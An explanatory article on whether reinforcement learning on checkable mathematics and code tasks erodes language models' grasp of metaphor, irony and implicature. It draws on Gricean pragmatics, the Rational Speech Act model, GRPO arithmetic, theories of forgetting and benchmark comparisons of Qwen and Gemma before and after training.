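# Does reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks weaken language models' understanding of figurative language?

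## What figurative language and outcome-based reinforcement learning are

Figurative language is language in which words mean something other than their literal sense, as in metaphor, idiom, irony and hyperbole. Outcome-based reinforcement learning trains a language model (a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece) by rewarding it only for its final answer. In the version discussed here, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a second program checks the answer and rewards the model if it is correct. Most of the training problems come from mathematics and code, where programs can check answers most easily. Developers began to use the method on a large scale around the end of 2024, and the resulting models are far better at such problems than their predecessors. Whether the same training weakens their understanding of what people mean but do not say is a separate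 question.

### The kinds of meaning at stake

A metaphor describes one thing as if it were another ("her lawyer is a shark"). An idiom is a set phrase whose meaning does not follow from its parts, such as "spill the beans" for giving away a secret. Irony is saying roughly the opposite of what one means, as when an office worker looks at a crashed laptop and says "great timing". Hyperbole overstates for effect ("this suitcase weighs a ton"). An analogy carries a structure over from one subject to another. Lambert's *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling* retells one that the computer scientist Yann LeCun offered in 2016, in which intelligence is a cake, unsupervised learning is the bulk of it, supervised learning is the icing, and reinforcement learning is the cherry. Lambert adds a metaphor to this analogy by saying that reinforcement learning has since become a load-bearing part of the cake.

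An implicature is something a speaker conveys without stating it. *Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one person asks "Did you leave fingerprints?" and the other replies "I wore gloves", implying that the answer is no. In a scalar implicature, using a weaker word implies that a stronger one doesn't apply. For example, on hearing that some students passed, most people conclude that not all of them did. Pragmatic inference is working out what a speaker means from the words, the context and what the speaker could have said instead. It relies on theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe, want and intend.

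People remember some of these meanings and have to work out others from context. They know that "spill the beans" means to give away a secret only if they have learned the idiom. They have to work out what "I wore gloves" means, because it would mean something else in a conversation about frostbite. New metaphors also have to be worked out. Over time, a meaning that people once had to work out can become a stored one, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that historical linguists trace how implicatures become idioms. Even a familiar idiom needs context, because a cook may have literally spilled some beans.

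In *Stands to Reason*, Phelps, Wilkens and colleagues (2025) read the reasoning that a family of models wrote before answering questions about idioms. They scored each model's ability to define a phrase separately from its ability to tell how a given sentence used it. The larger models could define most of the phrases, and their scores varied more on the reasoning about context. The smallest model often had no usable definition, so the researchers supplied one in the prompt. On a test of whether a paraphrase of an idiomatic sentence is right, its score then rose from 0.577 to 0.663, where 1 is perfect. On a test of telling literal from idiomatic uses of the same phrase, its score barely changed, from 0.499 to 0.487. Since a definition does not help much when the answer depends on context, a training method could in principle damage the inference and leave the stored knowledge intact, and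 a test of definitions would miss the damage.

### Grice's account of implicature

The standard explanation of how hearers work out meaning from words comes from the philosopher Paul Grice. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) observed that talk is normally a joint effort in which people expect one another to contribute what the conversation needs at that point. He called this the Cooperative Principle and grouped what it requires of speakers into four categories. Quantity means giving as much information as the purpose of the conversation requires and no more. Quality means not saying what one believes to be false or lacks evidence for. Relation means being relevant, and Manner means being clear, brief and orderly.

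Implicatures arise because hearers keep this expectation even when a speaker seems to violate it. Suppose a driver standing by a stalled car says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. Literally, the reply only says where a garage is. It is relevant only if the passer-by thinks the garage may be open and have petrol to sell, so the driver infers that he means this too. Grice described the general reasoning in steps. The speaker has said *p*, and there is no reason to think he has stopped cooperating. He could not be cooperating unless he thought *q*. He knows the hearer can work this out, and he has done nothing to stop the hearer from concluding *q*. He has therefore implicated *q*.

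Figures of speech fit the same pattern, as open breaches of Quality. Suppose a man says "X is a fine friend" after X has betrayed his secrets to a business rival. Everyone present knows he doesn't believe it, so unless the remark is pointless, he must mean some closely related proposition, and the closest is its opposite. "You are the cream in my coffee" is just as plainly false, but its opposite is a truism (no person is cream), so the listener looks instead for some way in which he or she resembles cream. Grice also combined metaphor and irony in this example. Said in the right tone, the sentence first yields "you are my pride and joy" and then, by irony, "you are my bane".

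Implicatures are hard to test for because speakers can cancel them. "Some of the students passed; in fact, all of them did" is not a contradiction, so a listener who takes "some" to leave "all" open has made no logical error. Grice also distinguished generalised implicatures, which a form of words carries unless something blocks them, from particularised ones, which depend on the occasion. The implicature of "some" is usually classed as generalised, and the one in the gloves example as particularised. He also accepted that an implicature may be indeterminate, since several different suppositions might each preserve the assumption that the speaker is cooperating. A multiple-choice test with one correct option per question does not allow for this. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists several problems with the theory, including that such principles predict implicatures that do not occur and that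 speakers often have goals other than cooperation.

### The Rational Speech Act model

John Stuart Mill described the reasoning behind "some" before Grice did, in an 1867 passage quoted in *Saying, meaning, and implicating*. A person who hears "I saw some of your children today" may infer that the speaker did not see them all, because otherwise the speaker would most likely have said so. Mill added the condition that the speaker must have known whether those were all the children. In this classic form the inference is all or nothing, so the listener draws it whenever the premises hold.

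The Rational Speech Act model turns it into a matter of degree. Goodman and Frank (2016), in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, present the model as a listener who reasons about a speaker, who in turn reasons about a simpler listener. Degen (2023), in *The Rational Speech Act Framework*, writes the three parts roughly as follows, with *m* for a state of the world that the speaker may want to convey, *u* for an utterance and P(*m*) for how likely the state was before anyone spoke:

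Literal listener: L₀(*m* | *u*) ∝ P(*m*) if *u* is literally true of *m*, and 0 otherwise

Speaker: S₁(*u* | *m*) ∝ exp(α · [ln L₀(*m* | *u*) − cost(*u*)])

Pragmatic listener: L₁(*m* | *u*) ∝ S₁(*u* | *m*) · P(*m*)

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", and each set of numbers is rescaled to add up to one. The cost term makes the speaker less likely to choose long or awkward utterances. The number α sets how strictly the speaker picks the most informative utterance. With α at 1 and the cost term at zero, the speaker chooses each utterance in proportion to the chance that it would lead a literal listener to the right state.

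In the smallest possible case, either some but not all of the students passed or all of them did, and the two are equally likely beforehand. The speaker can say "some" or "all".

| | Some but not all passed | All passed |
|---|---|---|
| Literal listener, on hearing "some" | 50% | 50% |
| Literal listener, on hearing "all" | 0% | 100% |
| Speaker's chance of saying "some" | 100% | 33% |
| Speaker's chance of saying "all" | 0% | 67% |
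| Pragmatic listener, on hearing "some" | 75% | 25% |

"Some" is literally true in both states, so the literal listener stays at 50/50. A speaker who knows that not all the students passed can truthfully say only "some", while one who knows that all passed can say either "some" or "all". "All" would make the literal listener 100% confident in the correct state, compared with 50% for "some", so the speaker who knows that all passed says "all" twice as often as "some", which means she says "some" one time in three. The pragmatic listener works backwards from these probabilities. With equal priors, hearing "some" makes the odds 1 to ⅓, or 3 to 1, that not all the students passed, so the listener is 75% confident of it.

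The 75% figure applies only to this toy case. If α is raised to 4, which makes the speaker much fussier, the listener's confidence that someone failed rises to about 94%. If α is 1 but the exam was so easy that everyone expected a full pass with 90% probability, "some" leaves the listener only 19% confident that someone failed. In Degen's own example, which has four cookies and five possible states, a speaker who knows that all four are gone says "some" one time in five.

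The model makes the phrase "reading literally" precise. A literal reader stops at the first row of the table. Going further requires considering what else the speaker could have said and having sensible expectations about the world. For hyperbole and metaphor, the model must also include uncertainty about what the speaker is trying to convey. Goodman and Frank use the example of a kettle that "cost $1000". Hardly any kettle costs that much, so the listener concludes that the speaker is probably conveying annoyance at the price rather than the price itself.

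Language models can have relevant background knowledge and still fail to use it when interpreting what someone says. In *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models*, Tsvilodub, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) asked three models of the 2024 generation what kettles, watches and laptops usually cost, and their estimates correlated with people's at 0.89 to 0.93. When the same models had to interpret what a buyer said about the price, the correlation dropped to between 0.37 and 0.53, largely because they tended to take the number literally. The Rational Speech Act model, though, describes which conclusion a sensible listener reaches, not the steps by which a brain or a neural network reaches it, so a language model could give the answers it predicts without doing anything like the calculation above.

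### From pretraining to verifiable rewards

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. The resulting base model has learned a great deal of language, including idioms, but it continues text instead of answering questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives a large base model the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model continues with George W. Bush, then mentions the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, and eventually gets to plant breeders' rights.

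Developers then apply some or all of three methods, which together make up post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to follow instructions and keep to a format by imitating example responses. In preference tuning, it learns from judgements about which of two responses is better. A common technique is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the model on such pairs without a separate model to score them. Lambert describes this stage as largely about style and preferences that are hard to quantify. The third method, RLVR, usually comes last, though some developers apply reinforcement learning directly to a base model.

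Lambert illustrates RLVR with the sum of all prime numbers below 20. The model writes out its working and puts its answer in a marked box, and a short script extracts the answer and gives a reward of 1 if it equals 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the script runs the model's program against a set of tests. Neither check examines how the model reached its answer. By contrast, if the model is asked to explain opportunity cost, a person or another model has to judge whether the explanation is clear and helpful. Figurative language mostly requires this kind of judgment too. A simple script can check whether a reply caught the irony in "a fine friend" only if someone first turns the task into a question with a fixed answer.

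Training of this kind produces reasoning models, which write out intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Distillation is a cheaper way to produce a reasoning model. Developers take a model already trained with RLVR and use supervised fine-tuning to train a second model to imitate its outputs. The second model writes similar traces and often solves similar problems, though it may never have been trained with rewards itself.

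### How a checked answer changes the model

*RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) describes the RLVR loop as follows. For a question Q, the current model produces a group of G answers, a₁ to a_G. A verifier V gives each answer a reward, rᵢ = V(aᵢ), which is 1 or 0. An update then makes the rewarded answers more probable and the others less so, and the process repeats with another question.

How much more probable depends on the algorithm. A widely used one, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), grades each answer against the rest of its own group. It subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation:

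Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

The result is the answer's advantage. Suppose a model gives eight answers to a problem and two are correct. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The update raises the probability of every piece of text in the two correct answers, including the reasoning, with a weight of 1.73, and lowers the probability of the text in the other six with a weight of 0.58. Implementations usually limit how much one update can change these probabilities.

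If only one of the eight had been correct, its advantage would have been +2.65, so a correct answer gets more weight when correct answers are rare. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Real runs repeat this process on a large scale. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used 512 problems per step and 16 answers per problem for 200 steps, or about 1.6 million graded answers.

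The update changes the same weights (the numbers inside the network) that the model uses for everything else, so it could improve or weaken other skills, even though nothing in the calculation refers to metaphor or tact. A gain on tasks outside the training is called transfer, and a loss is called forgetting.

### What "weaker" could mean

The simplest kind of decline is lower accuracy. If a model used to pick the right paraphrase of an idiom nine times in ten and now does so only seven times, it has become worse, provided the answer key is correct.

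A shift towards literal readings is harder to classify, because the words may allow the literal reading. For example, "some of the tests failed" can be read as leaving open the possibility that all of them did. Kou and colleagues therefore record which reading a model chooses as well as its accuracy, noting that a benchmark with a single correct answer cannot separate a change of interpretation from a loss of competence. The right reading also depends on the task, since "some" should be compatible with "all" in a logic exercise but usually not in a message from a colleague. A model that cannot tell these situations apart has a real deficit, whichever reading it prefers.

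A model can also keep an ability but use it less often. Researchers test for this by sampling many answers and measuring pass@N, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds. For a model that succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, pass@N equals 1 − (1 − *p*)^N. If training cuts a model's chance of explaining a certain joke from 60% to 10% per attempt, the model will still explain it at least once in 32 attempts about 97% of the time, so it has not lost the ability. The reverse also happens. On mathematics, Cheng and colleagues most often saw reinforcement learning raise success on one attempt but lower it over 1,024. However, pass@N is informative only when answers are open-ended. Random guessing on a yes-or-no question gives at least one right answer in five attempts 97% of the time, and many tests of implied meaning use yes-or-no questions.

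Whether a model lacks an ability or just doesn't use it makes little difference to a user who asks once and gets one reply. The distinction matters much more to a developer, who may be able to bring back an unused ability with a better prompt or a little further training.

### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

Studies of "reasoning" and figurative language compare models before and after reinforcement learning, before and after distillation, or with thinking switched on and off. Only the first comparison directly tests whether reinforcement learning harms a model's understanding of figurative language. It uses two checkpoints (saved versions of one model), one from before the reinforcement learning stage and one from after it, so that they differ by that stage.

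Comparing only the base model with the finished one can badly misrepresent the effect of reinforcement learning. Kou and colleagues measured how often OLMo-3-Think, an open model with published checkpoints, read "some" as "not all". The rate was 75.6% in the base model, fell to 39.7% after supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces, rose to 53.8% after preference tuning, and fell to 32.1% after reinforcement learning. When the developers instead applied reinforcement learning on mathematics directly to the base model, the rate was 78.2%, close to where it started. The effect of a training stage can therefore depend on the stages before it.

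Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher's traces, including whatever habits of phrasing and interpretation they contain. The student's own successes and failures play no part, so the side effects can differ from those of reinforcement learning. Cheng and colleagues trained the same two starting models on mathematics with each method. For Gemma-3-12B, which was already instruction-tuned, imitating a stronger model's solutions lowered scores on every kind of task outside mathematics, while reinforcement learning had mixed effects. (None of their tests concerned figurative language.) A distilled model's scores also depend on the model it started from. Phelps and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter distilled model whose developers had started from a version of Qwen with heavy additional training on mathematical text. On judging paraphrases of idioms, that starting version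 scored 0.691, the distilled model 0.812, and the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B 0.921. Distillation had therefore recovered about half of the loss from training on mathematical text.

Switching thinking on or off does not change a model's weights. The same model answers either immediately or after writing a reasoning trace, so any difference comes from the trace. Kou and colleagues found that thinking lowered Qwen3-8B's share of "not all" readings of "some" by 28 points, an effect a user can undo by changing a setting. This bears on reinforcement learning only indirectly, in that models with this training tend to write longer traces by default. A before-and-after comparison therefore mixes the effect of training with the effect of thinking if the earlier model answers immediately and the later one writes a long trace first. Kou and colleagues avoided this problem when comparing checkpoints by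 scoring the answer each one favoured without a reasoning trace.

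## Theory: why training on checkable tasks could help or harm other skills

RLVR on mathematics can affect a model's grasp of irony or implied meaning only through something the two kinds of task share. Cheng and colleagues propose that they share a set of reasoning strategies. Training makes the model use some strategies more often and others less often, and this change carries over to other prompts, where the favored strategies may or may not work.

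### Choosing a strategy and carrying it out

The proposal grew out of a comparison in which Cheng and colleagues sampled 16 responses from Qwen3-14B-Base to each of 240 questions in mathematics, science and programming, both before and after RLVR on mathematics. Another language model then grouped the responses by method. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the later responses used a method that appeared in none of the 16 earlier ones. On one programming question, all 16 earlier responses compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the later ones used a binary search. The model could already have used binary search occasionally before RLVR, since a method it uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 samples.

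Their theory splits each response into two stages:

π(*z*, *y* | *x*) = π(*z* | *x*) · π(*y* | *x*, *z*)

Here *x* is the prompt, *z* a strategy and *y* an answer. The first factor is the probability of picking the strategy, and the second is the probability of giving the answer using that strategy. A strategy is valid for a prompt if it can lead to a correct answer. A wrong answer can therefore come from an invalid strategy or from a valid one carried out badly.

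Training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*z*) · ln [*p*(*z*) / *q*(*z*)]

It is zero when the two are the same and grows as *p* puts more weight on outcomes that are unlikely under *q*.

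The effect on a prompt outside the training set, *x*′, depends on how closely the network's internal representation of it resembles those of the training prompts. This feature overlap, *c*(*x*′, *xᵢ*), is 1 if the representations are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. A strategy's support at *x*′ is the sum of the overlaps with all the training prompts for which the strategy is valid:

support(*z*) = Σ *c*(*x*′, *xᵢ*), over training prompts *xᵢ* where *z* is valid

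Let *S* be the set of strategies with the most support, and π₀ the starting model. Cheng and colleagues prove that, as β shrinks towards zero, the trained model's preferences approach

π_RL(*z* | *x*′) = π₀(*z* | *x*′) / π₀(*S* | *x*′) if *z* is in *S*, and 0 otherwise

Reinforcement learning keeps the starting model's relative preferences among the strategies best supported by the training prompts and drops the rest. Whether a strategy works on *x*′ does not affect whether it is kept, so the same rule can improve or worsen performance on *x*′.

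### An invented example

Suppose someone asks a colleague whether a report is any good, and the colleague replies, "The font is lovely." A language model has to infer whether the colleague liked the report. The percentages below are made up for illustration.

| Strategy | Before training | After training | Suits the font remark? | Suits the joke? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check literal truth step by step | 30% | 60% | No | Yes |
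| Infer the speaker's intent | 50% | 0% | Yes | No |
| Do both | 20% | 40% | Yes | Yes |

If mathematics supports literal checking and doing both equally, and supports inferring intent less, inferring intent disappears and the other two strategies double their shares. Literal checking rises from 30% to 60%, and doing both rises from 20% to 40%. The share of strategies that suit the font remark therefore falls from 70% to 40%. Some jokes work only if several links hold, so a reader has to test each link. If the model starts with the same preferences on such a joke, the share of suitable strategies rises from 50% to 100%.

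This result depends on doing both and literal checking having exactly equal support. If doing both had even slightly less, it too would disappear in the limit, and the suitable share for the font remark would be zero. If it had slightly more, it would be the only behavior left, and the model would handle both items.

Real training with a penalty has β above zero, which makes the result less extreme. Training then multiplies each strategy's starting probability by roughly exp(support/β). If support is 1 for the two surviving strategies and 0 for inferring intent, and β is 0.2, inferring intent keeps about 0.7% of the probability. The model would still have the skill but almost never use it, and only a test with hundreds of samples would be likely to reveal it.

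### What happens when the assumptions fail

The theorem assumes that training prompts are separable, meaning that their representations are independent enough for the model to adjust its strategy on one problem without disturbing another. It also assumes that the model can learn near-perfect answers with every valid strategy. If it can't, small differences in the strategies' reliability have a large effect on how often the model uses each one. Suppose literal checking gives the right answer to a mathematics problem 95% of the time and doing both gives it 90% of the time. With β at 0.01, a 60:40 split between them becomes more than 99:1. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves more generally that if the gap in reward between the best strategy and the runner-up is large enough relative to β, nearly all the probability ends up on the best one. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement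 Learning* (2026) reports a similar outcome in small simulations with a toy model that predicts each symbol from the one before it. Training with pass-or-fail rewards and a KL penalty removed almost all variety from the model's output for all eight random starting points.

The penalty must also be small but not zero. A plain policy-gradient step reinforces a more likely strategy more strongly, simply because the model samples it more often. If literal checking starts at 30% and doing both at 20%, literal checking gets one and a half times as much reinforcement, and its lead grows. Cheng and colleagues note that without any penalty the model collapses onto the valid strategies that were most likely at the start. In the invented example, only literal checking would remain, provided it also leads on the mathematics problems, and the suitable share for the font remark would again be zero. This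 matters in practice because some widely used training methods leave the penalty out.

Overlap is the hardest assumption to check. The theory holds the network's representations fixed, but real training can change them. Cheng and colleagues also do not measure the overlap between mathematics problems and any other kind of prompt. If a sarcastic remark had no overlap with any training prompt, the model's choice of strategy for responding to it would not change. Until someone measures the overlaps, the theorem is more useful for explaining a gain or loss afterwards than for predicting one.

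Finally, the theory predicts accuracy from the choice of strategy by assuming that training doesn't change how well the model carries out each strategy on the new prompt. If practice at mathematics makes stepwise checking more accurate everywhere, scores can rise without any change in strategy. They can also fall for reasons that have little to do with strategy. In one of Cheng and colleagues' examples, a prompt asked for five facts about axolotls, and the starting model correctly issued a single request to a lookup tool. After training on mathematics, the model issued the same request but didn't stop there. It invented further turns of the exchange and repeated the request, which the grader marked wrong. The theory also assumes that the model chooses a strategy once per response, but a model can adopt one reading of "some" in its reasoning and later drop it.

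### Why reinforcement learning should forget less than imitation

Unlike ordinary supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning trains a model on its own samples (on-policy data). In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) give a geometric reason why this should matter. Keeping only the model's correct samples produces the distribution closest to the starting model, in KL divergence, among all distributions that are always correct.

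The invented percentages also illustrate this. Suppose a mathematics problem can be solved either by checking literally or by doing both. The model's divergence from its starting point is 0.69 if it splits the probability 60:40 between these methods, 1.20 if it always checks literally, and 1.61 if it always does both. A teacher who demonstrates only one method therefore moves the student further from its starting point than necessary.

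Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning. They tried dozens of settings for each method and used no explicit KL penalty in the reinforcement learning runs. At the same accuracy on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier scores on general benchmarks, none of which tests figurative language. How far a model diverged from the starting model on the new task accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image classifier.

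The classifier's new task was to tell even digits from odd ones, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image. The researchers could therefore work out which correct labelling was closest to the starting model. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so forgetting depended on the distribution the model learned rather than on the training method. Distillation from an unrelated teacher offers no such closeness, because the teacher's output distribution has no particular connection to the student's.

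*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) also credits on-policy data with reducing forgetting, but found that the link between divergence and forgetting did not always hold. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on an arithmetic puzzle. Imitating a larger model's correct solutions raised its puzzle score by 25.5 points and lowered its average on other tasks by 36.4, while reinforcement learning raised the puzzle score by 60.4 points and left the other tasks about where they were. The model also forgot little under supervised training on its own answers if the researchers collected fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data, but a single batch from the starting model was not enough. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) adds a small experiment comparing supervised fine-tuning with a method in which a teacher model corrects the student's own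 outputs. The two produced almost identical drift, on a measure other than KL, but supervised fine-tuning retained 83% of earlier performance and the teacher method retained 95%, so the size of the drift evidently doesn't fully explain forgetting.

The theories also disagree about reinforcement learning without a penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that it ends at the correct policy closest to the start, which would preserve the 60:40 split. In Cheng and colleagues' analysis, it collapses onto the most likely valid strategy. The results differ because the proof in *RL's Razor* treats learning as a series of complete projections onto the nearest correct distribution, while Cheng and colleagues' analysis follows many small gradient steps. Gradient steps are closer to actual training, and *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) also derives a continuing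 fall in variety without a penalty. It is therefore safer to expect less forgetting than with imitation, rather than none.

### How imitation does its damage

Supervised fine-tuning can cause forgetting even when the demonstrations are correct. In Cheng and colleagues' framework, it reinforces only the strategies the teacher used, while reinforcement learning supports every strategy that would have worked. The result of supervised fine-tuning therefore depends more on the choice of teacher. In the invented example, if the teacher always checks literal truth, the student ends up with no suitable strategy for the font remark. If the teacher always does both, the student handles the remark and the joke, and outperforms the model trained by reinforcement learning.

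Imitating a teacher's wording can also do harm. Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, distinguish an answer's meaning from its wording. For example, "4", "four" and "The answer is 4" all answer 2 + 2. For a simple classifier that outputs one token (a single piece of text), they prove that fitting a teacher's preferred wording can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers on an earlier task, even when every demonstration is correct. Reinforcement learning rewards all correct wordings equally and leaves that boundary in place. The proof assumes that the starting model has no preference among wordings, which is not true of any real language model. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a related effect in practice. Much of the damage came from tokens where the demonstration contradicted a confident prediction by the model, and excluding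 those tokens from training nearly eliminated the forgetting.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, treat a model as a mixture that puts weight *w* on old behaviour and 1 − *w* on new. When the two do not overlap, supervised training on new data alone adds ln[1/(1 − *w*)] to the loss. This term reaches zero only at *w* = 0, so training steadily removes the old behaviour, however well the model had learned it. An objective of the kind used in reinforcement learning preserves the old weight, and it disturbs the old behaviour less when the two behaviours are further apart. But the proof assumes that the training target includes the old behaviour, and a program that checks mathematics answers does not add that behaviour to the target.

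Chen and colleagues found in simulations that reinforcement learning's advantage over supervised training in preserving old behaviour can reverse. When the starting model had one cluster of behaviour instead of two, it lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old behaviour under the supervised objective and 0.70 under the reinforcement learning objective. They argue that real language models resemble the case with several clusters. That seems right in general, but it leaves open whether interpreting a hint and solving a word problem are far enough apart inside a network for training on one to leave the other intact.

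### What a penalty for drift protects

Standard methods compute the KL penalty on the training prompts, so it may not protect a model's understanding of idioms. If those prompts are all mathematics problems, the penalty discourages changes in how the model answers them, but a change in how the model interprets idioms adds nothing to the penalty.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, make the point precisely by bounding the loss on an earlier task:

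loss in average reward ≤ *B* · √(*H* · *D* / 2)

*B* is the range of possible rewards, *H* is the maximum length of a response in tokens, and *D* is the average divergence per token, measured on the earlier task's prompts. For a one-token answer scored 0 or 1, a divergence of 0.02 limits the loss to 10 percentage points. For a response of 1,000 tokens, the same limit requires a divergence of 0.00002. Divergence on the new task can replace *D* only if the two sets of prompts are similar.

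Experiments support this, though not perfectly. Luo and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model that reads images and text on five tasks in turn. Without a penalty, its average accuracy fell from 59.3% just after learning each task to 48.5% at the end of the sequence. With the penalty, it fell less, from 58.7% to 52.2%. Across three model sizes, however, the penalty consistently reduced what the models learned and did not reliably improve their final accuracy. Chen and colleagues found that removing the penalty made little difference to forgetting, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions, and *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar result for image tasks.

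A very strong penalty can also hurt performance. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026), a penalty coefficient of 0.3 preserved variety on a planning task without hurting accuracy. On a mathematics task, the same coefficient cut the rate of success within eight attempts to 21%, compared with 82% for a method that replayed correct solutions from earlier in training.

Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, take a more direct approach by mixing general-purpose data back into the training. In their tests, this preserved abilities that training on reasoning alone eroded, such as visual perception. In Cheng and colleagues' terms, the added prompts support strategies that training on mathematics does not reward.

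### Predictions for figurative language

If the strategy account is right, RLVR on mathematics should raise scores on items that reward stepwise checking, such as a pun with several links to verify, and lower them on items where the literal content is true but irrelevant. Two starting models given identical training could move in opposite directions because they begin with different preferences and overlaps. The reasoning traces should also show more literal checking on items whose scores fell.

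A model's recall of memorized meanings should decline less than its ability to infer meaning from context. A model that no longer infers a speaker's intent by default should still do so in some of many samples, or when prompted to. Adding interpretation problems with checkable answers to the training should restore the missing strategies more reliably than raising the penalty on mathematics prompts.

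Distillation from an unrelated teacher model should usually harm a wider range of skills than reinforcement learning from the same starting point, although it could harm fewer if the teacher tends to interpret language well. If performance fell by similar amounts on idioms, jokes and implicatures while the strategies visible in the traces stayed the same, that would be evidence against the strategy account. It would suggest that training had made the model worse at carrying out its strategies, rather than changing which ones it uses.

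## Controlled experiments: models trained on mathematics and tested on ordinary language

Cheng and colleagues tested their two models on 18 benchmarks before and after training them on mathematics. Fourteen of the benchmarks are not mathematical, but none of those covers figurative language, so the closest evidence comes from tests of conversation, instruction following and common sense.

### Two starting models, one set of problems

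Cheng and colleagues started with two models, the base model Qwen3-14B-Base and the instruction-tuned Gemma-3-12B-IT. They trained each with GRPO for 200 steps on 48,000 mathematics problems. Separately, they fine-tuned each starting model on 40,000 correct solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-32B.

Four of their tests involve ordinary language. In CoQA, the model answers a series of questions about a passage, and a later question may make sense only after the earlier ones. IFEval tests whether the model follows instructions that a program can check, such as putting an email's title in double angle brackets. MC-TACO tests common sense about time, such as knowing that a vacation lasts longer than a walk. In HaluEval, the model judges whether a text contains made-up information. All scores below are percentages, and higher is better.

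| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after RL | Qwen after SFT | Gemma before | Gemma after RL | Gemma after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 87.7 | 80.9 | 82.9 | 80.3 |
| CoQA | 11.8 | 53.6 | 1.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 | 1.6 |
| IFEval | 66.2 | 59.6 | 22.0 | 69.3 | 68.1 | 23.9 |
| MC-TACO | 50.0 | 63.5 | 66.7 | 76.5 | 68.1 | 67.4 |
| HaluEval | 35.8 | 29.1 | 0.0 | 61.2 | 60.2 | 0.0 |

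After reinforcement learning on the same problems, Qwen gained 13.5 points on MC-TACO and Gemma lost 8.4. The two models moved in opposite directions on eight of the 14 non-mathematical benchmarks. The strategy account is consistent with this, but the models differed in more than their starting preferences, since only Gemma had been instruction-tuned. Gemma's loss on MC-TACO also did not come with a large gain in mathematics. Its score on the AIME 2024 competition problems rose only from 25.9 to 28.4, while Qwen's rose from 14.3 to 33.1.

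Cheng and colleagues also trained a version of Qwen on the same problems plus 5,000 programming problems. Its scores moved in the same directions, and they moved further on three of the four language tests. CoQA rose to 61.1 and MC-TACO to 71.7, while IFEval fell to 56.7.

### Changes in the form of the answer

Some of these scores are too extreme to reflect understanding. HaluEval requires a "Yes" or "No" answer, so a model that guessed at random would get about half the items right. Both models scored exactly zero after supervised fine-tuning. A loss of understanding would not make them wrong on every item, so the scoring program almost certainly did not find answers in the form it expected. Both models also scored zero on a set of science questions that limited responses to 4,096 tokens. Cheng and colleagues ran the fine-tuned models with thinking switched on, so a long reasoning trace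 could have used up the whole allowance.

CoQA is sensitive to length in a different way. Its score, F1, measures how far the words of a response overlap with those of a short reference answer:

F1 = 2 · *P* · *R* / (*P* + *R*)

*P* is the share of the response's words that appear in the reference, and *R* is the share of the reference's words that appear in the response. If the reference is "Paris", the response "Paris" scores 1. A ten-word sentence that includes "Paris" once has a *P* of 0.1 and scores 0.18. A 100-word response that includes it once scores 0.02, which is about the average for both models after supervised fine-tuning.

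Qwen's rise from 11.8 to 53.6 therefore probably came more from shorter answers than from better comprehension. Reinforcement learning can teach a base model to stop once it has answered. Gemma's rise from 52.3 to 78.6 may have a similar cause. Cheng and colleagues do not separate the effect of shorter answers from that of better comprehension. Training also does not always improve the form of answers. In the tool-use example about axolotls, the trained model kept writing after it had answered correctly.

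The IFEval results are harder to interpret. If the checker counts a reasoning trace as part of the reply, the trace can push the reply over a word limit that the answer alone would meet. This may account for much of the fall to 22.0 and 23.9 after supervised fine-tuning. Qwen's smaller fall after reinforcement learning, from 66.2 to 59.6, could be a real decline in its ability to follow instructions. Gemma's fall of 1.2 points is within the sampling error of a test with about 500 prompts.

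At least one of the HaluEval errors was a wrong judgment rather than a formatting error. The item asked which of two magazines started first, and the background text dated *Arthur's Magazine* to 1844–1846. A supplied answer named the other magazine, *First for Women*. Qwen correctly flagged that answer as false before reinforcement learning but accepted it afterward. Both replies were in the required format.

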